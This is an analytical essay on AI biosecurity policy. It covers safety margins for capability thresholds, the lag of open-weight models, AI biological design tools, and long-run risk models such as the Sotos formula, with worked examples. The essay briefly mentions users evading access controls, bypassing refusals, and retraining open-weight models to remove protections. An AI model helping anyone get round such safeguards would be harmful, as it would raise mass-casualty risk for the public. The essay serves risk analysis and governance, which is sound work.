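An error of 3 months is probably optimistic. The swap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that the choice of software alone can shift a score by up to two. Evaluators also have to work out what a score implies about danger, and to forecast how fast models will improve. If these errors are unrelated, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. With invented errors of 2 months for the test, 5 for the link between scores and danger, and 3 for the forecast, the total is

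$$\sigma = \sqrt{2^2 + 5^2 + 3^2} \approx 6.2$$

A perfect test would bring this down only to 5.8 and shorten the 10 per cent margin by less than half a month. Halving the error in the link between scores and danger would shorten it by more than two months. If that link is the weakest part, as the lack of any end-to-end test suggests, a study of what people can do with a high-scoring model would be much more useful than another set of hard questions.

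Cutting the response time is an even more reliable way to reduce the margin, because each month saved takes a full month off the margin, however large the test error is. A company can do this by writing filters, setting up vetting and securing its servers before any model requires them.

### Ways to write a margin into the rules

METR's template defines the margin in terms of test scores. A developer first gives its models tests that take few resources and compares the results with "pre-hazard thresholds", which it sets well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. When a model reaches one, the developer must start more resource-intensive evaluations and match its safeguards to the results, though reaching the threshold doesn't mean that the model is dangerous.

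Under the template, developers that have got that far should publish two sets of scores. The "early warning thresholds" are scores below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the dangerous ability. The "hazardous capability indicators" are its best estimate of how a model with that ability would score. The margin is the distance between the two, which outsiders can see. Before training a larger model, developers must also argue that it will not pass a dangerous level without the right safeguards, and a third party must approve the argument. The template leaves the scores blank.

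The pre-hazard tests come too late for the leading companies. Experts averaged 38.4 per cent on one of the suggested biology tests, and OpenAI's o1 had already scored 33 per cent. The tests suit the many developers a year or two behind, who could use them to avoid costly evaluations of models that pose no risk. The early warning thresholds would suit the leaders, but only with tests that their models don't already pass.

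The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers who sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and allow for gains in capability after the assessment and for the chance that people get around the safeguards. It must also allow for flaws in the assessment, such as testers failing to draw out the model's full ability or similar assessments having proved inaccurate in the past.

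These are most of the right factors. An evaluator would need the accuracy of past assessments to estimate *σ*, and would count the months until the next test because capability can increase after an assessment. But the code gives no figure for the margin and no method for calculating one, so a company can comply with a margin of two months or twenty. OpenAI's promise of "appropriate safety margins" repeats the standard without quantifying it. A regulator could ask each company for its response time, its estimated error and the chance of being late that it accepts, and then compare the answers.

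Another approach is to add warning levels between the existing thresholds. Each would depend on something testers can measure, such as how much time a model saves an expert team or how often an expert has to correct it. The company would commit in advance to a response at each level. Since these levels mark partial progress, one remaining weakness in the model would no longer justify doing nothing.

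The formula supports having several levels, because different responses need different margins. Suppose that each month without protection does 100 units of harm. Preparing safeguards takes 6 months and does 1 unit of harm for each month that they are early, so with an error of 3 months the preparation should start 13 months ahead. Restricting public access takes 1 month to arrange and does 25 units of harm for each early month. The tolerated chance of being late is then 20 per cent, so with the same error the restriction should start only three and a half months ahead. A single threshold for both would start the preparation too late or the restriction too early.

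More levels also mean more lines to argue about, and each line depends on a test with its own error. A level based on time saved would have fluctuated in 2026 as Anthropic changed the exercise. The company would have to keep some tasks fixed from one model to the next and accept some false alarms.

Anthropic already has something like a middle level. It treats both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 as CB-1, but it gave only Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Fable 5. Opus 5.5's results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has not said what test result separates models that get these safeguards from models that don't. If it did, outsiders could check the next model against that result before the company announced its decision.

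## How long a line holds once one model has crossed it

A margin of several months does little good if another company can release the same capability without safeguards. Anterola and colleagues quote two companies that recognize this. Google DeepMind writes in its framework that it expects to reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", and Anthropic calls safety a collective action problem.

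A threshold at one company therefore delays access to a dangerous capability and does not end it. The delay lasts until a rival with weaker safeguards reaches the same level, somebody publishes an open-weight model that matches it, or a thief copies the original. Whichever comes first ends the delay:

$$T = \min(T_{rival},\ T_{open},\ T_{theft})$$

The earliest of several uncertain dates tends to come sooner than people expect from looking at each one separately. As an invented example, suppose each of these three events is equally likely to happen at any time in the next twelve months. Each happens after six months on average, but if the three are independent, the first happens after three months on average.

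### Rivals and cheaper training

A rival can match a leading model within weeks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the first two models to complete the 32-step simulated network attack, came out sixteen days apart in April 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23 that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on an index of general ability kept by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic had published its safety report on Fable 5.1 less than eight weeks earlier.

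Large companies with similar safeguards can match each other without helping attackers much. The bigger worry is that developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less computing power, so more organisations can afford to do so. If the cost halved every eight months (again an invented figure), a model that took $800 million to train would take $100 million two years later. Some of the developers who could then afford to train one would have no threshold.

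### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of open-weight models as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had come out by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

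Others have measured the lag differently. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* reports an average that Epoch AI calculated from its own index. Epoch AI estimates the lag for cybersecurity in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the UK's AI Security Institute does so in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

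| Ability compared | Source | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| General | Raschka | 93 days (177 for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo) |
| General | Epoch AI, in *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* | About 4 months |
| Length of task | Mozilla | About 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Biology | None | Unknown |

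The general figures probably understate how long a capability has existed, because companies test and use their best models privately before selling them. Epoch's four-month figure also uses a generous definition of catching up. To allow for chance, Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counts an open-weight model as level if it beats the old leader in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

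All of these lags also describe past models. Raschka's figure shows how long open-weight models took to match Fable 5.1's score, but nobody yet knows how long they will take to match Fable 5.2's.

None of these figures measures the lag in biology. The lag in cybersecurity is about twice Raschka's overall lag, so one field can differ a lot from the average, and there is no strong reason to expect biology to match either figure. The nearest thing to a biological comparison comes from August 2025, when OpenAI was preparing to release its open-weight model gpt-oss. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger version scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

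OpenAI also trained copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology, to see the worst that someone else might do with it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that those copies still did less well than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released less than four months earlier and considered to be below its High threshold. So open models were then perhaps four months or a little more behind closed ones in biology. This figure comes from one developer's tests of models that are now sixteen months old, and it would be rash to apply it to Mythos.

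Other open-weight developers have seldom done such tests. In the RAND study *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four practices for evaluating open-weight models and looked for them in 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. The review covered evaluations in general, not only biological ones, but it suggests that an open-weight model could cross a closed company's biological threshold without its own developer noticing.

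### Why the form of release matters

Anterola and colleagues' multiplier for the form of release shows how two equally capable models can carry very different risks:

$$\Delta H_r = s_r \times \Delta H_{public}$$

Here Δ*H*<sub>public</sub> is the expected harm that the model would add if anyone could use it through the developer's own servers, and *s<sub>r</sub>* adjusts this harm for release condition *r*. With open weights, *s<sub>r</sub>* can exceed 1 because people can remove the model's built-in protections and connect it to other software.

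Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would add 30 expected deaths a year under ordinary public access, 3 under vetted access (a multiplier of 0.1) and 60 with open weights (a multiplier of 2). If the company restricts its model to vetted users and an equally capable open-weight model appears four months later, the restriction prevents 27 expected deaths a year for a third of a year, or 9 in total. If the open-weight model takes ten months to appear, the restriction prevents 22.5. Once that model is out, the added harm is about 60 expected deaths a year, whatever the company does with its own model.

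On these numbers, each month of delay in the open-weight release prevents nearly five expected deaths, while each month of vetting at the closed company prevents a little over two. A company may therefore do more good by persuading open-weight developers to wait than by tightening its own rules.

Measured multipliers are harder to find. Anterola and colleagues assumed theirs, and gave values only for cyberattacks, not for biology. They calculated that restrictions on the most advanced models would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access to bring the added cyber harm below $1 billion a year. They offer this figure as a target for auditors and do not suggest that any existing scheme meets it.

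A single multiplier also treats all attackers alike. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and technical skill, so well-resourced groups gain the most from them. If so, publishing a frontier model's weights would undermine CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical threshold sooner than the lower thresholds. This difference should shrink as hardware gets cheaper and smaller models improve.

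### What open-weight developers can do

Filters, identity checks and monitoring no longer apply once people can run a model on their own machines, so the developer has to rely on the safeguards it built into the model beforehand. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that reliable defences are less well studied for such models than for closed ones.

Training a model to refuse is the most familiar option but probably the least durable, because anyone who downloads the model can alter its behaviour.

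Leaving hazardous material out of the training data looks more promising than teaching a model to refuse, which leaves the knowledge in place. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that such filtering can prevent misuse more robustly, although it describes technical protections for open-weight models as immature overall. The protection is unlikely to be permanent, since a group with the right data and enough computing power could teach the model what its developer left out. Filtering also removes facts more easily than general skill at reading papers and finding mistakes, so it probably does more to keep a model below CB-1 than below CB-2. It also removes some facts that vaccine researchers need.

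Developers can also test for the worst case before they publish, as OpenAI did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider what it could do after malicious retraining. But the test uses the methods available at the time, and the model stays in circulation for years while people find better ways to train it and better tools to connect it to. Unlike a closed developer, which can respond to such discoveries, an open-weight developer has to allow for them in advance, so it needs a much wider margin for the same level of risk.

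A developer could also offer a model through its own servers first and publish the weights later. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, releasing it in October and publishing the weights in November. If the gap were six months instead of a few weeks, the developer could see how people misused the model, and outside testers could examine it, before it became impossible to withdraw.

Governments have few good options once a model's weights are public. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A ban would also have sacrificed considerable benefits. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who use a small model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves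 without a signal. A rule that applied only above some level of biological capability would exempt models like that one, but it would have little effect without international agreement, since the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

### Biological design tools

Company thresholds mostly don't cover biological design tools, which often come from developers who have never published a threshold. Researchers from six universities have warned that developers often release new biological models without even basic safety assessments, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026).

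These tools used to demand skilled users, which limited the danger, but that limit is weakening. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, RAND, 2026) found that agents built on language models can carry out initial interactions with such tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. The language model developer's threshold and monitoring still cover part of the combination if the model runs on the developer's servers, but if both the model and the tool can be downloaded, only the user sees how they are used.

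This concern is no longer only theoretical. In September 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, posted a preprint on AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria. In August 2026 a Stanford team announced that it had used generative AI, though not a chatbot, to design a synthetic virus, according to Bettelheim and Owens, who describe this as the first time anyone had used the technology to create an organism not seen in nature.

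Biologists disagree about how dangerous AI-designed viruses could become. Kaelber, who studies both AI-assisted bioengineering and how viruses move between species, describes two camps in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026). One expects an AI cleverer than any human to invent a virus that ends civilisation. The other, more dismissive camp thinks AI will add nothing to what the best human designers can do, and that an attacker would need an unfeasible amount of expertise anyway. Kaelber places Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who both have experience with AI and synthetic virus design, in the second camp.

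Kaelber rejects both views. He thinks AI tools already beat experts at certain design tasks, and so let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses. But he also thinks the tools can't invent a wholly new virus, and that people using them still need supplies. As evidence, he cites the success rate in a related task, designing proteins that attach to a target. About one design in a thousand worked in 2022 and about half did by 2025, so a small group can now do what used to take a large one.

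That is good evidence that one kind of work has become easier, but weaker evidence about weapons, since a person with a good design still needs materials, facilities and colleagues. The main dispute is over how much a better design would help such a person, and surveys don't resolve it. In one that Bettelheim and Owens cite, 70 per cent of more than 100 national security experts believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. This shows how worried the experts are, but they have no more data on attacks than anyone else. Hattab (2026), in *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence*, accepts that biological AI lowers barriers to misuse but says the size and practical importance of the effect are contested.

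Kaelber expects safeguards on frontier language models, or slower releases of them, to do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks, because the tools that matter most for biological design aren't chatbots. This is a problem for company thresholds. He would rely mainly on being able to counter pandemics of known viruses. His argument seems right for skilled teams, who can use the design tools directly, but it is less convincing for less skilled people, who may need a language model to operate the tools for them.

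### RAND's "if-then" plan

In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, published on December 8, 2026, Berke, Haydon and colleagues at RAND identify several hazardous capabilities that such tools might acquire, set risk thresholds for them and match each capability to policy responses. The plan includes steps that policymakers can take before a capability arrives. RAND says that no mechanism now exists for tying guardrails to specific advances in these technologies, and that current rules can't respond to a new hazard in near real time.

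An invented example of such a rule is that if a tool passes an agreed test of some hazardous ability, then public funders require its developers to limit access to verified scientists. Panjabi's triggers for government action have the same if-then structure. In RAND Europe workshops described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, specialists had already strongly favoured modular thresholds with responses fixed in advance. They also wanted to replace broad hypothetical scenarios with specific, measurable signs of risk.

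An if-then rule suits design tools better than chatbots in one respect, because a tool usually does one kind of task and testers can specify the dangerous version of that task more precisely than they can specify "significant" help to a novice. Somebody also has to monitor many tools from many developers. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience have begun to do this with a global index of advanced tools, which RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* builds on.

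Many of these tools are open from their first day, and a rule triggered by a published tool's capability comes too late to limit access to that tool. For such a rule to work, the "if" would have to be something earlier, such as a test before publication or the assembly of a dataset that would make the capability possible. Otherwise, the "then" would have to be something that still helps after release, such as tighter screening of DNA orders.

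### Five cases of suspicious use

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of possible weapons-related research that it had disrupted between December and August. Bettelheim and Owens report that two of the five involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. According to Kaelber, the users in all five had hidden which countries they were in.

Anthropic did not establish that any of these users wanted a weapon. It acknowledges in its report that the same work can serve good or bad ends and that sophisticated users can conceal their motives. Legitimate scientists do gain-of-function research, and a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has an innocent reason to hide their location. Anthropic also did not claim that Claude had brought a biological threat closer. It took the cases as evidence of substantial dual-use research "associated with state actors of concern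 who routinely evade our access controls".

If Anthropic is right about who these users were, the cases bear mainly on the upper thresholds. The users were researchers, some apparently backed by a state, rather than the novices CB-1 describes. But monitoring might be better at noticing researchers, who ask long and detailed questions over many weeks. The five cases are also only the ones Anthropic caught, and without an estimate of how many it missed, we can't tell whether such use is rare or common.

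Even this much is known only because the users went through Anthropic's servers. If the same five groups had used a downloaded model, there would probably have been no report. Anthropic says it needs signals about accounts and institutions to check who its users are, and retained data to detect misuse. The developer of an open-weight model has neither. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists the loss of visibility among the main risks of releasing weights, since the developer can't observe or trace what people do with them.

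As open-weight models improve, users who want to hide what they are doing have more reason to switch to them. If companies with closed models then report fewer cases of misuse, misuse may have declined, or it may have moved to open-weight models, where those companies can't see it.

### Measuring the time a threshold buys

Someone could measure the lag in biology fairly cheaply. For any level of biological capability *c*, it is

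$$L(c) = t_{open}(c) - t_{closed}(c)$$

where each *t* is the date on which a model of that type first reached the level. An independent laboratory would give the same tasks to every important closed and open-weight model as it came out. SecureBio already does part of this. In April 2026, SecureBio compared a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with leading models of both types, and it beat all the expert human scores on the fixed sets of questions.

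The lag should be measured on difficult tasks that still separate the models, because a saturated test would show no lag even if the closed models were far ahead. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many existing tasks are no longer very informative, but that a group of difficult ones still separates the models and accounts for most of the recent gains.

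The laboratory should test each open-weight model after retraining it for the worst case, under tight security and with the biological tools a capable user would have. It should also require clearer evidence of a match than Epoch's 5 per cent. A few human trials could then check whether models with equal scores give people equal help, since the lag in test scores might differ from the lag in uplift. The laboratory would need to repeat the measurement over several generations of models to see how much the lag varies.

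The purpose of a threshold depends on how long open-weight models take to match the leading closed models in biology. If they take three months, a closed company's threshold is mainly a warning, and the time it gives is too short to build any of the harder defences, which RAND expects to take more than four years. Governments would have to start on those defences well before the first model reached the threshold, and much of the argument about margins would shift from the closed companies to the developers who publish weights. If they take two years, a threshold at the leading companies would leave enough time to pass a screening law and stock respirators, and a wide margin there would be worth much more.

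## Where steady erosion would lead over decades

Even a two-year lead is short compared with the decades over which biology will keep getting easier. Eventually people will be able to run the equivalent of today's leading models on ordinary computers. Safety will then depend on the remaining barriers to entry and on how few people want to do harm. If only fifty people are able to cause a catastrophe, perhaps none of them wants to, but if fifty million are able and one in a million of them wants to, fifty people will have both the ability and the motive.

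### A bet on a million casualties

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, expected this problem to arrive quickly. Ridley, a science writer who is friends with both Rees and the man who bet against him, quotes Rees's prediction that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He meant organised terrorists and also "individual weirdos" of the kind who write computer viruses. On a website for long-term wagers, Rees bet that terrorism or error would cause a million casualties in one event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020.

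The psychologist Steven Pinker took the bet in 2017, with $400 for charity at stake. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article the two wrote together, sets out both arguments. Pinker thought that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous microbe. He also argued that complex plots tend to fail through accidents, incompetence, defectors or surveillance. Rees replied that one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world.

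COVID-19 caused far more than a million casualties, but the bet excluded natural pandemics. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had come from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. Rees and Pinker immediately agreed to wait for better evidence. In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if at least two of 11 named health agencies said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. They used a Metaculus question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), which resolved as "No", so Pinker won.

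Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, accepted that winning the bet would not resolve the scientific question. He had told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, which meant he thought he should probably have lost. The evidence is still disputed. A few weeks after the deadline, the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence, but called both explanations plausible. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency had new analysis but no new evidence. Members of a WHO advisory group wrote in Nature's *COVID's origins* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal source.

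The result is weak evidence for or against Rees's longer-run argument. If such an event had a 1 per cent chance each year, Pinker would still have had a 96 per cent chance of seeing none in the four years from 2017 to 2020. A proven leak would have counted as Rees's "bioerror", but an accident among professional virologists wouldn't have shown that thousands of outsiders had become able to do the same. The episode is more useful as a warning about evidence, because millions of people died and five years later nobody could establish whether human error was the cause.

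### When many people are able and almost nobody is willing

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities, even though nearly everybody would still have been peaceful. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual". He hypothesises that some level of technology would make devastation extremely likely unless the world became much better at policing and at cooperating. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or something comparably bad for the world economy.

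Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The history of nuclear weapons shows why the question is open. The physics became widely known, but the material for a bomb stayed scarce and expensive. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no smaller group has ever had them. One remaining barrier can therefore limit a weapon's spread for decades, even as the others disappear. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because nobody chose how hard a bomb would be to make.

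He also says that a period of vulnerability can end if protection becomes affordable. Otherwise, his general remedy is real-time worldwide surveillance, which in some cases would have to be in place before the dangerous technology arrived. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns of the drawbacks of relying too much on governance. Someone who shares Hanson's dislike of the remedy still has a reason to want modest limits on AI models now, if those limits would make drastic ones less likely later.

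Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned the worry into a formula. Let *E* be the number of people or groups able to end civilisation, and *P* the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the time by which there is an even chance that somebody has done it is

$$T_{50} \approx \frac{0.7}{E \times P}$$

For a million able people with a one-in-a-billion chance each, the formula gives about 700 years. The result is the same for 10,000 people with a one-in-ten-million chance each. Both cases carry a 1 per cent chance that the end comes within the first ten years, and Sotos suggests that governments plan around that earlier date because *E* or *P* might rise without warning. The formula also works for a smaller catastrophe if *E* and *P* are redefined.

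Sotos estimated *E* by counting the names on scientific papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. About 1.56 million names appeared, some 180,000 of them on five or more papers. The count measures how many people have relevant training, but it is a very poor guide to how many could cause a catastrophe, and Sotos says that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. There are no data for *P*. The formula is useful for seeing how the two quantities trade off, but the forecast of "decades to centuries" that Sotos bases on it depends on guesses.

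Sotos treats everyone able to carry out an attack alike. In the risk-chain model from Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More*, the most likely attacker changes from a powerful actor to a weak one as the number of steps in an attack falls. Over several decades, steady erosion could therefore change the kind of attacker as well as the number of attackers. For years it might mostly help states and large organisations, which have a lot to lose, and then fairly abruptly start to help individuals.

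Montague (2023) argues in reply that anyone developing such a dangerous agent would need a large research programme, and that intelligence agencies should concentrate on finding traces of such programmes. (Montague credits Sandberg and Nelson with the view that small actors together pose most of the danger, though their own summary is more conditional.) Montague's advice works if developing the agent takes many people and a lot of equipment. It would stop working if AI let a few people do it in an ordinary laboratory, so it would be worth tracking the size of the smallest team that can complete a difficult but harmless project.

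### Two rates

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people are able to cause a mass-casualty event, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The expected rate is then 0.001 events a year, and the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 5 per cent.

Now let the able group double every five years, so that it passes a million by the end. The expected number of events is

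$$0.001 \int_0^{50} 2^{t/5}\,dt \approx 7.4$$

At least one event is almost certain over the 50 years, but there is an 80 per cent chance that none happens in the first 25, even though the number of people able to cause one grows 32-fold in that time. Half of the expected events come in the last five years. In Sotos's formula, this growth cuts the time to reach an even chance of an event from about 700 years to 33.

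Defences work in the other direction, by lowering the chance that an able person succeeds. If they halve that chance every five years, they exactly cancel the growth of the group, and the 50-year risk stays near 5 per cent. More generally, if the able group doubles every *a* years and defences halve the chance of success every *d* years, the expected number of events per year at time *t* is

$$\lambda(t) = 0.001 \times 2^{\,t/a \,-\, t/d}$$

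The outcome depends heavily on which of the two is faster. With the able group still doubling every five years:

| Defences halve the chance of success every | Expected events in 50 years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.4 | 99.9% |
| 10 years | 0.45 | 36% |
| 5 years | 0.05 | 5% |
| 4 years | 0.02 | 2% |

The difference between the last two rows grows after year 50. If defences only keep pace, the risk never stops accumulating, and a catastrophe becomes likely after several centuries. If they stay slightly ahead, each decade is safer than the last, and the total risk over all future time is less than 3 per cent.

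Keeping pace for 50 years would be hard, though, because it means halving the chance of success ten times, a roughly thousandfold cut. Sotos points out that a defence counts only once it is fully in place, which for a new agent can mean detecting it, developing a remedy, making billions of doses and distributing them before the disease takes hold. The able group can't keep growing for ever either, because only so many people have any interest in biology. Nobody has measured how fast that group is growing or how fast the chance of success is falling.

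In the same example, a threshold by itself prevents only about 7 per cent of the expected events if it pauses the able group's growth for six months and growth then resumes at the old pace. A two-year pause prevents about a quarter, leaving 5.6 expected events. Slowing the growth permanently, so that the group doubles every ten years instead of every five, reduces the expected number to 0.45.

A short delay is worth more if somebody uses it to build defences. Suppose defences will eventually improve as fast as the able group grows. If that improvement starts five years late, the 50-year risk is about 9 per cent instead of 5, and if it starts ten years late, the risk is about 17 per cent. A threshold that holds the able group steady until defences start improving avoids most of that increase. If nobody builds defences in the meantime, the threshold mainly postpones the problem.

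### Four ways it could go

The barriers might hold. Novices would keep failing at lab work even with each new generation of models, AI would save experienced scientists time without getting them past the hardest steps, and ambitious projects would still need large teams. A late threshold would then work well, because it would never interfere with research that was safe all along. An early one would hinder such research every year without preventing any harm, although nobody at the time could be sure of that.

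The barriers might erode slowly. Each model would look acceptable compared with the one before it, while the total gain since some fixed year kept rising. People would finish harmless test projects a little more often, with smaller teams and less training. A late threshold that waits for clear proof takes effect when many people can already do dangerous biological work and open-weight models already have the capability. If the developer compares each model only with its predecessor, the threshold may never take effect. An early threshold does much better, provided the developer measures from a fixed baseline.

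Slowly eroding barriers and barriers that hold look much the same for years. In either case, one would expect a bench trial to show a small, uncertain effect and a long period to pass without attacks. Companies therefore have to choose between an early and a late threshold before anyone can tell whether the barriers are eroding. Repeating the same trial every year would show this sooner than anything else, because a steady rise over four or five trials is easier to recognise than a small effect in one.

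In a sudden fall, by contrast, a developer publishes the weights of a model that can do something no public model could do before, and the able group suddenly grows. In the running example, if the group goes from 1,000 people to 20,000 in the tenth year and then stays there, the 50-year risk rises from 5 per cent to 56 per cent. The useful signs all come before the release and include a closed model far ahead of the open ones on difficult biology tasks, a shrinking gap between the two, and an open-weight developer that has not tested what its model could do after hostile retraining. A late threshold fails completely in this case because the proof comes only after the weights are public. An early threshold works only if it binds the developer who publishes the weights. At a closed company, an early threshold gives the rest of the world some notice of the coming capability.

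Finally, defences might outpace the erosion. The signs would be that suppliers catch a rising share of test orders, health authorities notice and contain natural outbreaks sooner, and governments keep paying for both in years without a pandemic. Announcements and budgets are weaker signs, because a country can fund a laboratory long before the laboratory makes anyone safer. In this case a late threshold would eventually be right, though an early one would still be useful until the defences exist.

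### What forecasters expect

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely it was that people would cause a major epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* defines such an epidemic as one that kills more than 100,000 people or does more than $1 trillion of damage. The participants first estimated the probability outright, then estimated it again on the assumption that AI had acquired one of 13 capabilities, in some cases with safeguards in place.

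The last column below takes the median expert's figure for one year and, purely as an illustration, holds it constant for 50.

| What the experts assumed | Risk in 2028 | Same yearly risk for 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.3% | 14% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 53% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living virus | 1.25% | 47% |
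| The same, with safeguards on both AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% | 18% |

In the last row, frontier models must stay closed and have protections against users who try to bypass their refusals, and the law requires suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. The experts thought these measures together would cancel nearly all of the added risk. That supports combining thresholds with physical controls, although the experts were estimating how well the safeguards would work, without evidence from a trial.

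Most participants expected AI to reach the troubleshooting level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Read literally, the study then implied a risk for 2028 of 1.5 per cent, up from 0.3 per cent.

The next survey does not bear that out. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026), questioned 30 generalist forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists around the time of Active Site's laboratory trial. AI had passed the troubleshooting test by then, yet the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The different panel may account for part of the gap. But the most likely explanation is that people give a capability more weight when it is hypothetical than once it has arrived and nothing terrible has followed. They may have been wrong to worry beforehand, or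 they may have got used to the capability.

The same panel's predictions for the trial had been too high. The virologists' median forecast was that 40 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks, and the generalists' was 16 per cent. The actual figure was about 5 per cent. Across the two surveys, forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and overestimated how useful it would be in the lab.

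Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The spread of estimates also narrowed considerably. Some of that narrowing may be learning, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers, and people tend to move towards a group's view.

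They then estimated the risk under different results from a repeat of the trial. If a quarter of the AI group finished and only 5 per cent of the internet group did, the median risk would be 0.7 per cent. If half the AI group finished, it would be 1.3 per cent. They expected the barriers to hold much better than that, with 7 per cent of the AI group finishing in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. But the first panel badly misjudged the pace of AI, so it would not be very surprising if a repeat trial exceeded those figures, and that would be one of the earliest signs of erosion.

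The panel's estimates varied widely around the median. In the first round, a quarter of the panel put the annual risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, which is at least 200 times as high. A company that accepts the lower figure has little reason to restrict anything on these grounds, but an annual risk of 1 per cent adds up to roughly a two-in-five chance over 50 years.

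### Why sceptics are unmoved

Biological attacks have been rare, and the known ones have been small. A cult in Oregon made 751 people ill in 1984 and killed nobody. Anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 killed five. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* found that most of the life scientists consulted at more than 30 Swiss institutes rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats. They pointed out that the tools had been available for years, and that the 2001 letters were the only large-scale misuse of research so far.

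This record counts against some versions of the long-run argument. If all of Sotos's 180,000 experienced authors had been able to cause a mass-casualty attack, and one in a million of them had done so each year, we would expect three or four such attacks in 20 years, with a less than 3 per cent chance of seeing none. So either far fewer people are able to cause such an attack than there are trained biologists, or far fewer than one in a million of those able would do so each year. The prediction that started the bet, that thousands or millions of people would have this ability by 2020, looks wrong or at least early. So do the forecasts that *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* collected as examples of a myth, including one from 2003 that home molecular laboratories were not far off.

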